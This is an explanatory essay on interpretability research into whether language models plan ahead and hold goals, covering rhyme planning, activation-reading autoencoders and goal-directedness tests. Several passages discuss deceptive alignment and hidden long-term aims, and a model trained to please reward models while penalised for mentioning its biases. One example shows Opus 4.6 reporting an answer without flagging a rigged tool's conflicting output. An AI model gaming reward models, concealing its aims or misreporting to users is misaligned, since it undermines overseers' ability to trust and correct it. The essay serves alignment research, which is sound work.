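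Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan. The researchers suggest that it may have failed in Opus because the autoencoder reads the wrong layer, the plan is spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

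Another experiment used an edit that did not name the new output. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in those instructions, and steering with the difference, produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit therefore did more than change the probability of a word it contained. However, the result concerns an incentive rather than a planned word, and the model's behaviour in this setting was sensitive to small details.

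In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't think it had planned to deceive the user.

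### False statements in fluent descriptions

Descriptions often make false claims about the prompt. For the couplet, the descriptions referred to an introductory sentence that did not exist. In tests on ordinary text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The repeated mentions of a rabbit are therefore more credible than a single mention would be. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and claims about a plan might not follow the same pattern.

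A high reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder's text is true. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports that a public autoencoder scored 0.712 on new data, within the range Anthropic gave, but notes that the reward doesn't penalise false statements. The reconstructor can learn to use any text that reliably accompanies an activation, whether or not it is true.

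*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments that changed the summaries used in the first stage of training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder was fairly robust to irrelevant statements in the summaries. But one trained on entirely implausible summaries reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. When an autoencoder describes a plan, an intervention is therefore much stronger evidence for that plan than reconstruction accuracy.

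### Tests outside Anthropic

Other researchers have begun to test the lens on models with public weights. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on one such model. Anthropic published his account in a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies lenses for eight models.

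*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens is clearly finding something significant, but warns against over-interpreting after-the-fact explanations. That risk is high for planning, because a reader who knows how a line ends can easily pick the matching word out of a long ranked list. With the public code and an open model, researchers could instead choose a large sample of couplets in advance, swap the predicted rhyme only at the line break, and count how often the next line changes to suit the new word.

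## What planning implies about goals inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from the carrot couplet and the cosine problem that models think ahead about future goal states and use these representations to "select for goal-maximizing behavior". The experiments support the claim that Haiku sometimes thinks ahead. "Goal-maximizing" is a stronger claim, because maximising a goal means choosing among options by how much each would advance it. A model that did this might pursue its objective in situations its developers never tested, whereas a plan for a rhyme lasts only until the end of the line.

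### From a planned word to a goal

Spelled out, the argument seems to run as follows:

1. Before writing a line, the model represents a word that could end it.
2. That representation helps determine the words before the ending.
3. The model represents more than one possible ending.
4. Therefore, the model selects its words in order to reach a goal.

The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is good evidence that the first two premises hold for the carrot couplet, but not that they hold for everything a model writes.

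The third premise holds for the couplet too, but a model can represent alternatives without comparing them. As Sion points out, a probability distribution can represent several possible futures. A forecast of a 60% chance of rain and a 40% chance of sunshine represents two outcomes, but the forecaster isn't choosing between them. Haiku may have switched to "habit" because it rated that word second best, or only because "habit" was the strongest candidate left.

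Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A program could list some rhyming words, pick one at random and fill in the line backward from it with common phrases. It would represent the ending early, use it to choose the earlier words and hold several alternatives, without ever evaluating whether one ending is better than another. Its goal could be said to be ending the line with the word it picked. Haiku has a goal in that minimal sense too, but whether it has one in any stronger sense is an open question.

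### Search, value and recovery

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a much higher standard. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that lower the loss. The network it produces may be more like the bottle cap, or it may run a search of its own. If it does run a search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

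The couplet experiments found neither a search nor an objective of this kind. To find such an objective, researchers would have to identify a signal that rates each candidate ending, then show that changing the rating changes Haiku's choice. It would be hard to distinguish such a rating from an ordinary probability, because an exact next-token predictor's scores also depend on what could follow each word.

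The injection experiments are weak evidence against the idea that Haiku plans a word to serve a further goal. If Haiku chose "rabbit" to complete a rhyme, it should reject a word that doesn't rhyme. But when the researchers injected "green" after a line ending in "light", Haiku wrote a line that led up to "green". However, the injected feature may have been strong enough to override any check on the rhyme.

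A model with a goal should also keep pursuing it when its usual route is blocked. Suppose Haiku has planned "rabbit" and a researcher forces the line to begin "His hunger was a powerful", which leads naturally to "habit". If Haiku were aiming for "rabbit", it would look for another way to reach the word, perhaps "His hunger was a powerful thing for a rabbit", whereas without that goal it would probably take the easier ending. The 25 poems provide partial evidence of such a goal, because the same "rabbit" feature led to the word by different routes. But the feature was present from the start of each line, and nothing blocked the route once Haiku had begun. The Sokoban agent provides stronger evidence, since it changed some of its planned routes when they turned out to be blocked.

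Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. So a model could not meet their definition and still behave as though it had a goal.

Checking what persists across contexts would help to show what the goal is. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour in training can't show whether it is aiming for doors or for red things, so it would have to be tested in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The "rabbit" features offer little to test in this way, because they were active only at one line break.

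### Whether goals are in the model or in the description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding standard, the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps explain and predict its behavior. By this standard, we can reasonably say that Haiku wants to end its line with "rabbit", because someone who assumes so can predict much of the line. The system doesn't need to perform a search or contain an internal list of values. Several descriptions of the same system can also be right at once, provided each predicts well.

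Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict the behaviour by assuming the agent pursues that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random. But the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and all three hypotheses predict the same path. Similarly, Haiku's goal in the couplet might be "rabbit", a rhyme, a good poem, or text that resembles its training data.

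They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. Two systems may pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, and a system may reach a goal without representing it. Their example is a study of mice whose brain cells recorded progress through a task instead of a particular destination. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

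That result shows that separately trained networks needn't encode a task in the same way, but not that a single network lacks a readable representation of its aim, since the classifier used only weights, not activations. The broader criticism is harder to answer, because interventions can establish that a representation controls the output but not which description of the goal is right. Varying the situation, as with the red doors, can at least rule out some descriptions.

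### Measuring how models pursue a given goal

Other researchers test goal-directedness by giving a model a goal and watching how it behaves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model could get by using its abilities fully. They estimate R* by testing each part of the task separately. In one task, the model has to measure blocks with a noisy tool and then build the tallest possible two-block tower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

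Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most fell short of what their abilities allowed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model with the best-known example of rhyme planning, was not among the three that came closest to a full score, so it did not pursue the goals in its prompts especially strongly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training to keep answers short may have lowered the scores, because taking many measurements conflicts with being brief.

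In a recovery test, a tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally more likely to rebuild, except in the Gemini family. This shows persistence in the models' visible actions while the goal was still written in the prompt. It doesn't show whether anything inside the models represented the finished tower.

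*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B as an agent moving through small mazes one step at a time. When the goal was behind a locked door, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the agent associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

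Probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the agent's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the agent often pursued its goal sensibly with faulty information. But there are only four possible moves, and one or two of them are usually right, so perhaps a quarter to a half of the wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map.

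Before the agent began its written reasoning, another probe correctly predicted all of its first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because paths through a maze often continue in the same direction for several steps.

Activation patching gave a weaker result. The agent's move changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the tokens the probes had read did not change the move. The agent's behaviour is better evidence of a goal than the couplet is, but its internal plan is less well established than the plan to end the couplet with "rabbit".

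### Predicting writers who plan

A language model might also represent future words without having any goal. Poets often choose a rhyme before they fill in the line. A network trained on their lines predicts them better if it infers the chosen rhyme, because the probability of each word is a sum over the possible endings. On this reading, the representation of "rabbit" at the line break is a prediction of the rhyme the writer chose.

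This reading accounts for much of the evidence. It explains why models trained only on existing text can plan, and why several endings can be active at once. It also explains why researchers have not needed to find a rating of the endings, since prediction requires only the probability of each one.

Haiku's guess about the ending helps shape the line it writes. When the model generates text, no other writer is choosing the ending, so the guess can't be right or wrong about someone else's choice. Researchers can change the ending by changing the guess. For someone worried about a model's behaviour, the guess's effect on the text matters more than where the representation came from. A model that infers a dishonest author and continues the text accordingly will write dishonest text, even if it has no dishonest aim of its own.

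The deflationary reading explains why training produces the representation, and the interventions show how that representation affects the text the model writes. The two are compatible unless we assume that a prediction can't control the output, or that anything that controls the output must be a goal.

A pure predictor and a model that aims for rhymes should sometimes behave differently. If the poets in the training data miss one rhyme in ten, an accurate predictor should miss about as many, while a model that aims for rhymes should miss only when it can't find one. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally rhyme better than their base versions, which would be expected if later training had shifted them from typical endings to rewarded ones. But the tuned models might still only be predicting text, in this case the text of a better poet.

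### The argument that fixed computation rules planning out

One can also conclude too little from the evidence. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The argument is that some planning problems take far more computation as they get larger, so a network that does the same amount of computation for every token can't be solving them in general.

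This is partly right, as the factoring example from Cao and Vempala showed, but the premise isn't quite accurate. Attention reads every earlier position, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can perform. A model can also spread a computation over many tokens.

A model that plans poorly in general could still make a small plan. Planning a rhyme takes only a few steps, and the line doesn't have to be the best possible. Maar and colleagues similarly argue that people are poor planners in general but still plan ahead when they speak, and that a model could do the same with simple heuristics.

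Even a fixed number of layers can allow more lookahead than one might expect. The small transformer that worked backward through trees gained about one step per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network with k layers that can look ahead

1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps in a graph. That is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can reach this solution, given suitably chosen examples of written reasoning. The result concerns an idealised search task, so it doesn't show that any production model looks that far ahead.

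How far ahead a model learns to plan depends heavily on its training. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on planning problems of a single depth, with a learning signal only when every hidden step was correct. The models learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested, but not very far. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study that mixed shallow and deep problems, in which even small models planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one forward pass. Planning far ahead is therefore hard at least partly because the model has to discover a method, and not only because it needs enough layers to run it.

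*LLMs Can't Plan* argues that models are useful for proposing plans that a separate program then checks. Its objection is a good reason not to trust a model's plan for a large delivery network without that check, but it doesn't cast doubt on the same model's ability to prepare a rhyme.

### A model trained to please flawed reward models

The closest example of a lasting goal in this literature is in a model that researchers trained to have one. During reinforcement learning, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about a study of reward models' biases. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

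The model also began to act on biases that this further training had never rewarded, including some it learned about only from the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it had acquired a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a set of separate habits. It might instead have learned that an AI assistant is the kind of character that shows such biases. A fixed list of habits is unlikely to explain why the model acted on biases described only in the prompt, but learning this more general role could.

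To look for the goal inside the model, the researchers trained a new transcoder with 10 million features. One feature represented the biases described in the documents. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or the biases. But when the researchers formatted 100 short questions or statements as dialogues with an assistant, it was active on all of them, whatever the subject. Without that format, it was active on only one. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were each active on 19 to 100 of the dialogues.

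The features also affected what the model wrote. One bias was a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often added such a verse, although training had never directly rewarded it. When the researchers inhibited the bias features where the verse would begin, the probability of the verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.

After listing some law schools, the model tended to add an irrelevant reminder. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% included a reminder to call the emergency services about crimes, and 56% included a reminder to vote. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

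The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly. Most of the support came from features that are active in ordinary recipes, such as those for herbs, which now promoted "chocolate" directly. Training had explicitly rewarded this bias and seems to have made much of it automatic. The goal still had some influence, because suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

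Psychologists separate goals from habits by changing the value of the outcome. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may stop once the food makes it ill, which suggests that it was pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, the behaviour is more like a habit. Researchers could tell this model that reward models now penalise chocolate. The model should then stop recommending chocolate if it was doing so to score well with them, but continue if the recipe features control the answer.

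A model can plan without having a lasting aim. In the couplet, Haiku prepared for a particular later word, but the features for that word were active at one token. The trained model has something like a lasting aim, since its bias features were active in every kind of dialogue, but the graphs don't show it preparing for a particular later outcome. The graph for the extra verse starts from the verse's first word, "And", when the requested poem was already complete, so it can't show whether the model had shaped the poem to lead into the verse.

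### Hidden long-term aims

Hubinger and colleagues describe a particularly worrying case, which they call deceptive alignment, in which a model does well on its training objective only as a means to an objective of its own. Such a model would have to represent an outcome far beyond the current text, choose its present answers because of that outcome, and keep doing so throughout training. In the couplet, the model does the first two on a small scale, over seven words.

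It doesn't show the third, and the mechanism at the line break couldn't produce it alone. Activations last only as long as the text they belong to. To pursue an aim over many conversations, a model would have to store it in its weights and reconstruct it each time, or leave itself notes where it can. The bias features show one way to store an aim in the weights, because the dialogue format was enough to activate them, but in that case researchers had trained the aim into the model.

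A model would need to plan in order to pursue a hidden long-term aim, so one that couldn't prepare for later text at all would be less of a worry. But planning is poor evidence of a hidden aim, because ordinary training also favors planning in models without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model with a hidden aim plans some of its rhymes, and that 95% of models without one do too. Finding a planned rhyme then multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

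Failing to find a goal inside a model is only weak evidence that it has none. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their current methods would quite possibly miss the important computation in a dangerous model. They used documents describing the biases to help find the bias features, and they leave open whether the same approach would reveal a subtler goal that no document describes. Researchers could search for such a goal by starting with features that stay active across unrelated conversations, then testing whether those features make the model prepare for outcomes that no prompt has asked for.
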